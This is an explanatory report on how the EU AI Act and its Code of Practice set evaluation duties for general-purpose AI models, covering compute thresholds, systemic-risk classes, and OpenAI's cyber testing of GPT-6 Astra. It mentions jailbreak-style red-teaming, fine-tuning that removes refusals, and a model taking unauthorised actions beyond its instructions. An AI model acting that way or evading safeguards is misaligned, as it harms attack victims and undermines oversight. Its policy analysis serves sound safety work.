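# How regulators specify testing and evaluation requirements for general-purpose AI models

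## What the rules cover and who writes them

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform many distinct tasks and be built into many products. Examples include the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In the European Union, companies that release such models have legal duties under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Companies with the most capable models must evaluate them for large-scale harm. The Act states that duty in a few lines and doesn't specify a test or pass mark. The detail comes from guidelines, a code of practice and, eventually, technical standards, most of which are not legally binding.

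Under the Act, a provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, and many duties depend on that event. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models.

### Models and systems

Under Recital 97 of the Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on a GPT model. The same model may also be part of a coding assistant, a customer-service bot and a tool for summarising medical notes, each from a different company. The recital excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

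The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. It sorts systems into four levels of risk, mostly by what people use them for. Software that sorts CVs or scores exams, for instance, counts as high-risk, according to the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*. The rules for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, however customers use it. AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, are a borderline case. In its questions and answers on agents, the Commission treats the agent as a system and the underlying model as regulated separately, although the model's autonomy and use of tools can help determine whether the model falls into the most strictly regulated class.

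Testing CV-sorting software is fairly well defined because the tester knows its purpose. The tester can collect real CVs and check whether the software ranks them as good recruiters would and whether older applicants fare worse. With a general-purpose AI model, customers will choose the uses later, so before release the tester has to guess which harms are plausible and build tests for those. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the European Commission explains that such models need rules partly because they can serve a variety of tasks and so form the basis for a range of downstream systems.

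The answer also depends on the tools and time the model is given. A model that cannot break into a computer network from a chat window may manage it with a command line, web access and several hours to work. A low score is ambiguous, because either the model lacks the ability or the tester failed to bring it out. Testers use techniques such as prompting, tools or fine-tuning to bring out a model's full abilities, so that a test does not understate them. This work is called elicitation. The EU's code of practice makes some allowance for both problems. Providers that follow it must leave a safety margin for abilities that emerge after the assessment and for tests that elicited too little, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a summary by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

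### The main kinds of evaluation

Model evaluation here means any method of measuring what a model can do, tends to do or causes. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or problems with known answers. The tester runs the model on all of them and reports the share it gets right. Benchmarks are cheap to run and repeatable, and testers can use them to compare models. They are less informative about what a person could do with the answers, and they lose their value if the questions have leaked into the model's training data.

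In red-teaming, which the Act calls adversarial testing, people or other AI models try to make the model do what its provider meant to prevent. For example, a tester might disguise a request for a poison recipe as a scene in a novel. A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness, but even a hundred failed attacks don't prove that it has none, because someone outside may have more time or better ideas.

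An uplift study measures how much a model helps people perform a task. Researchers give two groups the same task, for example planning a laboratory procedure, and let one group use the model while the other has only ordinary sources such as a search engine. The difference in performance is the uplift. This method comes closest to showing regulators whether the model makes a harmful act easier. However, it is slow and expensive, and for the worst harms nobody can safely run the real task, so researchers substitute a harmless one that requires similar skills.

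Agent tasks test what a model can do when it acts. The tester gives the model tools, a goal and an environment, such as a mock company network with a planted security flaw, and checks whether it reaches the goal. The result depends heavily on elicitation, because better tools or a longer time limit can turn a failure into a success without any change to the model.

The code of practice lists all of these methods, as the Future of Life Institute shows, along with simulations and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a bad trait so they can study it. Providers choose the methods from the list that suit the risk, but they must also do some open-ended testing to find properties that nobody had thought to look for.

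### From the Act to a test

Articles 51 to 56 of the EU AI Act cover general-purpose AI models. Articles 51 and 52 determine which models count as the most capable, Article 53 sets duties for all providers, and Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models, and Article 56 provides for codes of practice. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the Act. Because it is an EU regulation, it binds providers without needing national laws to implement it.

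*Article 53* of the EU AI Act requires providers of ordinary general-purpose AI models to document their testing, but it does not specify which tests to run. Providers must keep a technical file that includes the testing process and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless the model is in the most capable class.

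That class consists of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", or systemic-risk models for short. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model has these advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). *Article 55*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, requires providers to evaluate these models under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to include adversarial testing.

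The article does not contain those protocols or specify who must write them. CSET (2025), a think tank at Georgetown University, called the Act "relatively vague" about what providers must do in practice to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Several further documents provide that detail.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the document closest to the Act itself, appeared on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began. The guidelines mainly explain who has to comply, by setting out when a model counts as general-purpose, when it counts as a systemic-risk model, and which company is its provider. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act definitively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, as the law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, so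 a provider would be unwise to ignore them.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") sets out how to test models. Independent experts wrote it under the AI Office's supervision, and it is not legally binding.

European standardisation organisations write harmonised standards, which are technical documents, at the Commission's request. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal cites it, a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must initially assume the provider complies with the duties the standard covers. No harmonised standard yet exists for general-purpose AI models. Article 53 allows providers to rely on a code of practice until one does, so the Code is meant to be temporary.

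The Commission can also make binding rules. It adopts implementing regulations after consulting a committee of member-state representatives. Their use in this field is narrow. Under Article 92, the Commission must use them to set the arrangements for its own evaluations of models, and under Article 56, it may use them to impose common rules if a code of practice fails or proves inadequate. It can also use delegated acts to change what technical documentation must contain, or to specify how providers measure and calculate some of the figures in it. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within three months.

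The Code gives the most detail on how to run a test, but it is not legally binding, and the binding texts give little detail. The Code's exact legal weight therefore matters a good deal.

### The Code

Work on the Code began in July 2024, led by thirteen independent experts whom the AI Office appointed. The European Commission counted more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders and member states. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and reviewed over 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops. They missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group on data and technology policy. The final text came out on 10 July.

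The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has three chapters, each written by a different group. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose AI models. The chapter on safety and security is only for providers of models with systemic risk, and it contains nearly all of the code's material on evaluation.

Signing is voluntary, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have judged the Code adequate, so a provider can point to it to show that it complies with the Act. Following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity, however. Article 53 reserves that for harmonised standards, so a signatory that carried out every measure could in principle still be in breach. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, confirmed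 this when it amended the Act in July 2026. Its recital 41 describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and granting no presumption of conformity. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025), had correctly warned that following the Code is not in itself conclusive evidence of compliance, while CSET wrote in July 2025 that it offers a presumption of conformity.

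The Omnibus also removed a power that might have given the Code more legal force. Previously, the Commission could approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity across the EU. Now it assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes the result. Article 53 still refers to an "approved" code, but recital 41 makes clear that a code the Commission has assessed as adequate is enough.

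A provider that prefers not to sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission has made more laborious than signing. Non-signatories have to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act, for example with a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. The European Commission warns that they may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. For signatories, the AI Office will focus on whether they follow the Code. The think tank interface (2025) expected these differences to make the Code the practical route for most providers. It contrasted the Code with the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the G7's Hiroshima process, international schemes with no enforceable law behind them.

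Most of the large Western developers have signed the code of practice. Euronews reported about 26 signatories on 1 August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The page gives no reason for the drop, but notes that some signatures may not appear immediately. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign, and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not listed.

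The number of signatories is a poor guide to how much testing the Code governs, because many are small companies and the safety and security chapter matters only to those with a systemic-risk model. The few leading laboratories that signed matter more for evaluation than the total number of signatories.

The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign each new version. In the meantime, it chairs a Signatory Taskforce, which is meant to keep companies from applying the Code in different ways.

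### The timetable

The duties, the power to enforce them and the deadline for older models arrive a year apart.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers that place general-purpose AI models on the market from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Providers must bring models already on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance |

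The first two dates are from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and the third is from the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). For the first year, providers had duties that the Commission could not enforce. During that time, the AI Office held informal talks with them and promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. That promise has lapsed. Fines can now reach €15 million or 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

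The 2027 date applies to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 and GPT-4, for example, which CSET classed as systemic-risk models in July 2025. A provider may therefore have one model under full enforcement and an older one still in transition, and Wilson Sonsini advises companies to record each model's status.

The AI Omnibus postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk AI systems but left the dates for general-purpose AI models unchanged. The high-risk requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators explained the delay by saying that standards and national authorities were not ready. General-purpose models had no harmonised standard either, but they did have the Code, which may partly explain why their dates did not change.

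## Which models must be evaluated

The duty to evaluate in Article 55 applies only to systemic-risk models. These are general-purpose models that either have capabilities on a par with the most advanced models or that the Commission has designated as systemic-risk. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, serves as a shortcut for deciding whether a model is general-purpose and whether it belongs in the systemic-risk class. The threshold is 10^23 operations for a general-purpose model and 10^25 for a systemic-risk model, with exceptions to both.

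### General-purpose models

A small company may find it hard to apply the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add an indicative criterion. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language (text or speech), images from text, or video from text. Language comes first because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

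The threshold of 10^23 operations is roughly the amount of computation needed to train a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) on a large amount of data. Recital 98 of the Act mentions models of that size as general-purpose. The Commission's eight example models took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations to train. Its draft had set the threshold at 10^22, according to Freshfields. The Commission raised it after deciding that several of its smaller examples, which universities and nonprofits had trained purely for research, did not represent the models the Act should cover.

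A model's capabilities take precedence over the training-compute threshold of 10^23 operations. A speech-transcription model may have taken 10^24 operations to train, but it isn't general-purpose because it performs only one narrow task. The same goes for models that only compose songs or sharpen images. A model below the threshold is still general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Since only general-purpose models can belong to the systemic-risk class, a specialised model for designing proteins would be exempt from the evaluation duty, however dangerous its output.

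The evaluation requirement applies only if the provider also places the model on the EU market. A provider can do this by offering the model through an app, a download or a programming interface. Internal use also counts if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU, so a laboratory could have to evaluate a model that no customer uses directly. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the EU market, but another company builds the model into a product it sells there, that company becomes the model's provider.

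### Systemic-risk models

*Article 51* of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

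The definition of high-impact capabilities changes as the most advanced models improve. A model that ranked among the most advanced in 2023 may be ordinary by 2026, and the European Commission accepts that the level is not fixed. The 10^25 figure, however, stays the same until the Commission changes it, so each year the presumption covers more models that are well behind the frontier.

Designation is meant for the opposite case, a model whose compute is low but whose abilities or influence are not. *Recital 111* of the Act describes it as a complement to the threshold, to be based on an overall assessment. *Annex XIII*, which Prighter reproduces, lists the criteria:

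- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, including special inputs such as biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, along with the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- reach among businesses, with a high impact on the EU market presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
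- the number of registered end-users

The annex does not weight these criteria or set a passing score. The 10,000-user figure creates a presumption about market impact only, and the Commission would still have to judge the model as a whole.

### Calculating training compute

For large "dense" language models, which use all their parameters on every piece of text, the European Commission gives a common approximation:

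C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. The factor is 6 because, for each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to calculate how to correct the parameters.

| Model | Calculation | Training compute | Above 10^25? |
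|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |

Both models are far above 10^23, so both are probably general-purpose, but only the larger one is presumed to be a systemic-risk model. The smaller one would also be presumed to be a systemic-risk model if its provider trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

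The formula overstates compute for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their providers can count the operations directly or calculate them from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. In one example, the Commission uses Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and assumes 50 percent utilisation. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days.

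Providers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30 percent. That margin is wide near the threshold, since an honest estimate of 9 × 10^24 could be made when the true figure is 1.17 × 10^25.

Which compute a provider counts can matter as much as the formula. As a general rule, it counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used for fine-tuning and for generating training data that isn't public. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. Suppose the provider of the 70-billion-parameter model had used the 400-billion-parameter one to write 5 trillion tokens of private training text. At two operations per parameter per token, that adds 4 × 10^24 operations and brings the smaller model's total to 1.03 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold.

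Providers can leave out compute used for evaluations, red-teaming, failed experiments, and generating publicly accessible synthetic data. They can also leave out compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation, where a developer trains another model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the parent.

Training compute used after a model's release still counts, because the Commission treats everything from the start of the main training run onwards as one model, including the provider's own later updates. A model can therefore enter the systemic-risk class when it is already on the market, so its provider has to keep tracking the total.

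### Notification and rebuttal

Article 52 of the Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission once its model meets the threshold, or once it becomes known that the model will. Large training runs take a lot of planning, so the Commission expects providers to estimate compute before the main run starts and to notify then if the estimate is above 10^25. In principle, the AI Office learns of a model months before anyone can test it. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached it. If a provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider.

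A provider can argue in its notification that, exceptionally, its model does not present systemic risks. The most promising argument is that the model isn't among the most advanced, despite the compute used to train it. The provider bears the burden of proof and must submit actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools. It will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.1 × 10^25 has a better chance than one at 10^26.

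A provider can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue on other grounds that it poses no systemic risk. But the Commission won't accept safeguards as grounds. For instance, a model that refuses to help with cyberattacks still counts as a model with systemic risk, because the provider has to keep checking that the refusals work.

The Commission must give reasons for its decision, and before rejecting an argument it must let the provider see a draft and respond. The duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. If it accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the provider, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

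For a model that the Commission designates based on Annex XIII, the duties start when the provider learns of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Code of Practice offers signatories more limited relief for models that stay in the class. Many new models, such as cheaper versions of a flagship, closely resemble older ones. Under Appendix 2 of the Code's safety and security chapter, a signatory can skip some testing if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". Signatories make this comparison separately for each risk, so a model might qualify for reduced testing on cyberattacks but not on biological weapons.

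A safe reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or have completed the Code's full risk assessment. If it completed the assessment, its provider must have found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report with its evaluation results and reasons for release. The signatory must also know the reference model well, including its architecture, capabilities and safeguards, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

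The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The signatory foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm in question.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- The signatory knows of no difference in the model's design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk.

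If the model qualifies, the signatory does not need independent external evaluators for that risk and does not have to give outside evaluators free access for monitoring after release. The signatory must still notify the Commission, identify the model's risks and run the benchmarks.

This spares providers from repeating expensive tests on a weaker model related to one they have already examined. The weakness is in the choice of reference model. A model from before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if it never went through the Code's assessment, and a lightweight benchmark may miss an ability that only thorough elicitation would reveal.

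### Modified models

Many companies fine-tune someone else's model on their own data. In principle, the European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a working test, the Commission checks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

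For the 400-billion-parameter model above, a third of the original training compute is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, equivalent to training it on another 5 trillion tokens. A company that fine-tunes it on 10 billion tokens uses about 2.4 × 10^22 operations, or one five-hundredth of that amount. If the company doesn't know the original training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

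A company that uses more than a third of the original training compute to modify a systemic-risk model becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model, with its own duties to notify and evaluate. If the original model isn't in the systemic-risk class, the company generally only has to document its changes, but the original compute still counts towards the modified model's total. For example, using 4 × 10^24 operations to modify the 70-billion-parameter model would exceed the one-third limit and bring the total to 1.03 × 10^25, which would put the modified model in the systemic-risk class.

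The Commission deliberately set a high threshold for when modifying a model brings duties. A spokesperson said companies making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened", according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that, while the guidelines were still in draft, the AI Office assumed no existing modification was large enough to bring systemic-risk duties.

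Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is, though. A short round of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, which may raise the risk more than training it on a trillion extra tokens of legal text would. The guidelines leave some room for this, because the one-third compute threshold is only indicative and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. But the European Commission tells companies in its FAQ that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and the only circumstance it gives is exceeding one-third. A company that uses little compute to remove safeguards would probably not have to evaluate the modified model.

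### Open-weight models

Providers of some open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do not have to keep a technical file, supply documentation to companies that build on the model or, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative. These exemptions do not apply to systemic-risk models, so the provider of an open 400-billion-parameter model in this category has the same evaluation duties as the provider of a closed one.

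Providers of models below the systemic-risk class do not have to keep a technical file on their tests if they release the model under an open licence. The European Commission requires that the licence let people freely access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and that the provider publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence may include proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. Licences that allow only research use, or that require a separate agreement above a certain number of users, do not qualify. Nor do models that people can reach only through a paid or advertising-funded website. The provider of the 70-billion-parameter model could therefore use the exemption by releasing it under an open licence, but would lose the exemption by charging large companies for the model.

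Applying the same evaluation requirements to open and closed systemic-risk models makes sense, because anyone can remove the safeguards from downloaded weights and the provider can't recall the copies. If anything, testing before release is more important for open models.

### Compute as a trigger

Compute is convenient for regulators because companies plan it in advance, so it can be compared with a fixed number before there is a model to test. A capability test needs a trained model, and its result depends on how well testers elicit the model's capabilities, so a provider hoping to stay below a capability limit would have a reason not to try very hard. The European Commission says compute combines model size and the amount of data in a single figure that is fairly easy to estimate, though it calls that figure "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Laws in California, New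 York and South Korea also use compute thresholds, set higher than the EU's.

According to Recital 111, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risk. Better training methods make compute a weaker predictor. If a new method produced the same abilities with a quarter of the compute, a developer could match the 400-billion-parameter model with 9 × 10^24 operations, and the Act would not presume that the new model was a systemic-risk model.

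Distillation creates a similar gap. A small model can learn much of what its parent can do, yet the parent's training compute doesn't count towards the small model's total. Generating private text with the parent does count, but it takes far less compute. Producing a trillion tokens with the 400-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10^23 operations, a forty-fifth of what it took to train. The gap matters more when a company distils a competitor's model and has no experience of such testing than when one company owns both models and already has to assess the parent.

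Compute used at inference, when people run the model, is even harder to account for. Many recent models do better when they have longer to work on a problem, and agents may run for hours. The Act's count covers only activities that improve the model before deployment, so two models with identical training compute can perform very differently in use. Annex XIII lets the Commission consider autonomy and tools, but only if it decides to examine a particular model.

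The threshold also covers a growing number of models that are no longer exceptional. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold. Raising it would spare those providers from notifying the Commission and arguing their case, but it would still miss the efficient or distilled models that are already below the threshold, and would miss more of them than before. Compute therefore seems a reasonable way to decide who must notify the Commission, but a weak way to decide which models are dangerous enough to test.

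### Changing the thresholds

The Commission can change the 10^23 criterion and the one-third rule by revising its guidelines, and has said it may use benchmarks to identify general-purpose models in future. It can change the 10^25 threshold only by a delegated act, which Article 51 requires it to adopt when necessary to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. In an earlier Q&A, the Commission said it could adjust the figure, add thresholds or do both. Its research centre has also commissioned work on alternatives, including *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025).

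In February 2026, an internal list of the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But the Commission had "de-prioritised" new rules on the criteria for designating models, as Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) also reported. That postponed the problem of capable models that fall below the threshold, although LexisNexis cautioned that "de-prioritised" might not rule out action in 2026. The European Commission's undated web page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the 10^25 threshold as "currently under review".

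The compute threshold was still 10^25 in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026, days before enforcement began. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have designated any model, adopted a delegated act on the threshold or revised the guidelines. The AI Office published a new FAQ in 2026. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the FAQ explains how compute thresholds relate to systemic risk, and how responsibility for a fine-tuned model depends on the extent of the changes and who controls the resulting system.

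## How the duty to evaluate becomes a risk assessment

Article 55(1) of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing (point (a)), and to assess and mitigate systemic risks (point (b)). A risk assessment combines evaluation results with other evidence to judge how likely harm is, how bad it would be and whether the provider should go ahead.

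The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), from working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, merges the two duties into one procedure. In its first four commitments, signatories agree to write a Framework, identify the risks of each model, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the signatory adds safeguards and starts again from risk identification.

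Cyber offence, the risk that a model enables large-scale attacks on computer systems, is a good worked example. OpenAI has signed the Code, published a Framework written partly for the Code, and released detailed test results for GPT-6 Astra, which it launched in September 2026.

### The Framework

The Safety and Security Framework describes how a provider assesses and limits systemic risks across all its models. It must set out the provider's risk tiers, the safeguards required at each tier, and the points in development at which the provider will run extra tests. It must also describe whether outside bodies, including governments, influence decisions to release a model.

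A signatory must finish its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the compute threshold, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. The Commission expects providers to notify it before a large training run begins, so the tiers should exist long before there are test results to compare with them. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days but doesn't have to approve it. The Code calls a Framework "confirmed" once it has passed the provider's own internal approvals.

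At least every 12 months, the provider must check whether the Framework still suits its models and whether it has followed the Framework. It must check sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests that the Framework isn't working. Each update needs a changelog that gives reasons for the changes.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the public summary of the company's Framework under the Code and its framework under California's frontier AI law. When announcing it in May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that an older document, the *Preparedness Framework*, remained the foundation of its approach. The *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. It requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches High, and also during development for one that reaches Critical.

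For each risk with tiers, the framework must also include the provider's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. OpenAI's public summary contains no such estimates, though the Code lets signatories publish a shortened version. Forecasts would be useful for cyber offence, where models have moved up the tiers quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a capture-the-flag exercise (a type of hacking contest) in August 2025, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent three months later. OpenAI then began planning as though every new model could reach High. It first treated a deployed model as High in February 2026 and declared Astra Critical in September.

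### Identifying the risks

Every signatory must assess four "specified" risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN):** the model makes attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by finding software flaws automatically or by letting less skilled attackers hit critical infrastructure.
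- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

Signatories must also search for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, discrimination, child sexual abuse material and the concentration of power. Signatories then keep only the risks that meet the Act's definition of systemic. This can exclude many risks, because a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. A harm that much weaker models cause just as readily may not qualify, however common it is.

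Under the Code, providers have to consider a model's capabilities, its propensities (tendencies), and its affordances, such as the tools it can use and how the provider releases it. For cyber offence, the ability to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) is a capability, a tendency to ignore access restrictions is a propensity, and a command line with an internet connection is an affordance. A model that can write exploits may be much more dangerous if it also has that propensity and affordance.

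OpenAI's public Framework lists only the four specified risks. Its definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. That threshold suits a cyberattack on a power grid, but it would be hard to apply to discrimination or harm to mental health, which build up over many small cases. The open search therefore seems to have had little effect on the published document, although OpenAI may have identified more risks in what it sends the AI Office.

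### From scenarios to evidence

For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios that describe how it could lead to harm. The Code leaves their number and level of detail to the provider. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, describes two ways in which the model could cause severe cyber harm. Malicious users could use it to attack well-defended systems, or the model could take unauthorised actions when nobody has asked it to do anything harmful. Assessing malicious use requires tests of the model's hacking skills and of how hard its refusals are to bypass. For unauthorised action, testers also need to check whether the model stays within its instructions when breaking them would be easier.

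Signatories gather some of the evidence from outside the model. They can review research and past incidents, interview experts, compare other models on the market or forecast trends, and they use what they learn to design the tests. They then run model evaluations, including open-ended ones, and each test must meet quality criteria. Once the model is on the market, they keep collecting evidence from user feedback, reported incidents and outside researchers.

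OpenAI's cyber tests of Astra combined benchmarks with work by human experts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists four public benchmarks and two internal ones. One of the public ones, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives the flawed code, a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, and has to build a working attack. It gets partial credit for 16 intermediate steps, such as reading memory that should be off limits, and full credit if it runs its own code. OpenAI takes the best result from five attempts at each flaw.

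Astra scored 100 percent, but OpenAI suspected that the model recalled some of the flaws from its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead exploited a different one it recalled from 2024. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after the end of Astra's training data. Astra still did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

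Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. According to OpenAI, the model built a chain of exploits that started with the browser opening a file and ended with commands running on the host computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary account to full control. This is stronger evidence than the benchmarks because Astra found the flaws itself, in software that the developers had tried to secure.

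### Risk modelling and estimation

Signatories must model each risk, because test results alone do not show how much harm to expect. This means specifying the pathways from the model to the harm. For a cyberattack, the pathway might begin when a criminal gains access to the model and gets past its refusals. The model would then have to find a usable flaw, the exploit would have to work against the real target, and the defenders would have to miss it. Astra's capability tests mostly bear on the middle steps. The other steps depend on the provider's safeguards and on how well potential victims protect themselves.

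From this, the provider estimates the probability and severity of harm. The Code allows almost any format, from a one-word score such as "moderate" to a probability distribution. If a provider put the yearly chance of a major attack at 1 to 5 percent and the damage at €1 billion to €10 billion, the expected loss would be between €10 million and €500 million a year. The highest figure is 50 times the lowest, and someone would still have to decide whether any loss in that range was acceptable.

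OpenAI writes that it currently estimates severity and probability for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, and that it is at an early stage of doing so for manipulation. It expresses these estimates "where appropriate and practicable" through tiers that describe what a model can do. *Path to Astra* gives no figure for the likelihood of a severe attack and states only that OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Outsiders can follow the evidence about Astra's abilities in some detail, but not how OpenAI gets from those abilities to expected harm. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that companies' frameworks often do not explicitly link capabilities to their potential real-world impact.

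### Tiers

A systemic risk tier is a measurable level of capability or risk that the provider sets to decide which safeguards a model needs. Providers must define tiers by what the model can do, and may also use its tendencies or risk estimates. They must include at least one tier that the model has not reached. Providers must use tiers for the four specified risks, but for risks found in the open search they may use other criteria if tiers don't fit.

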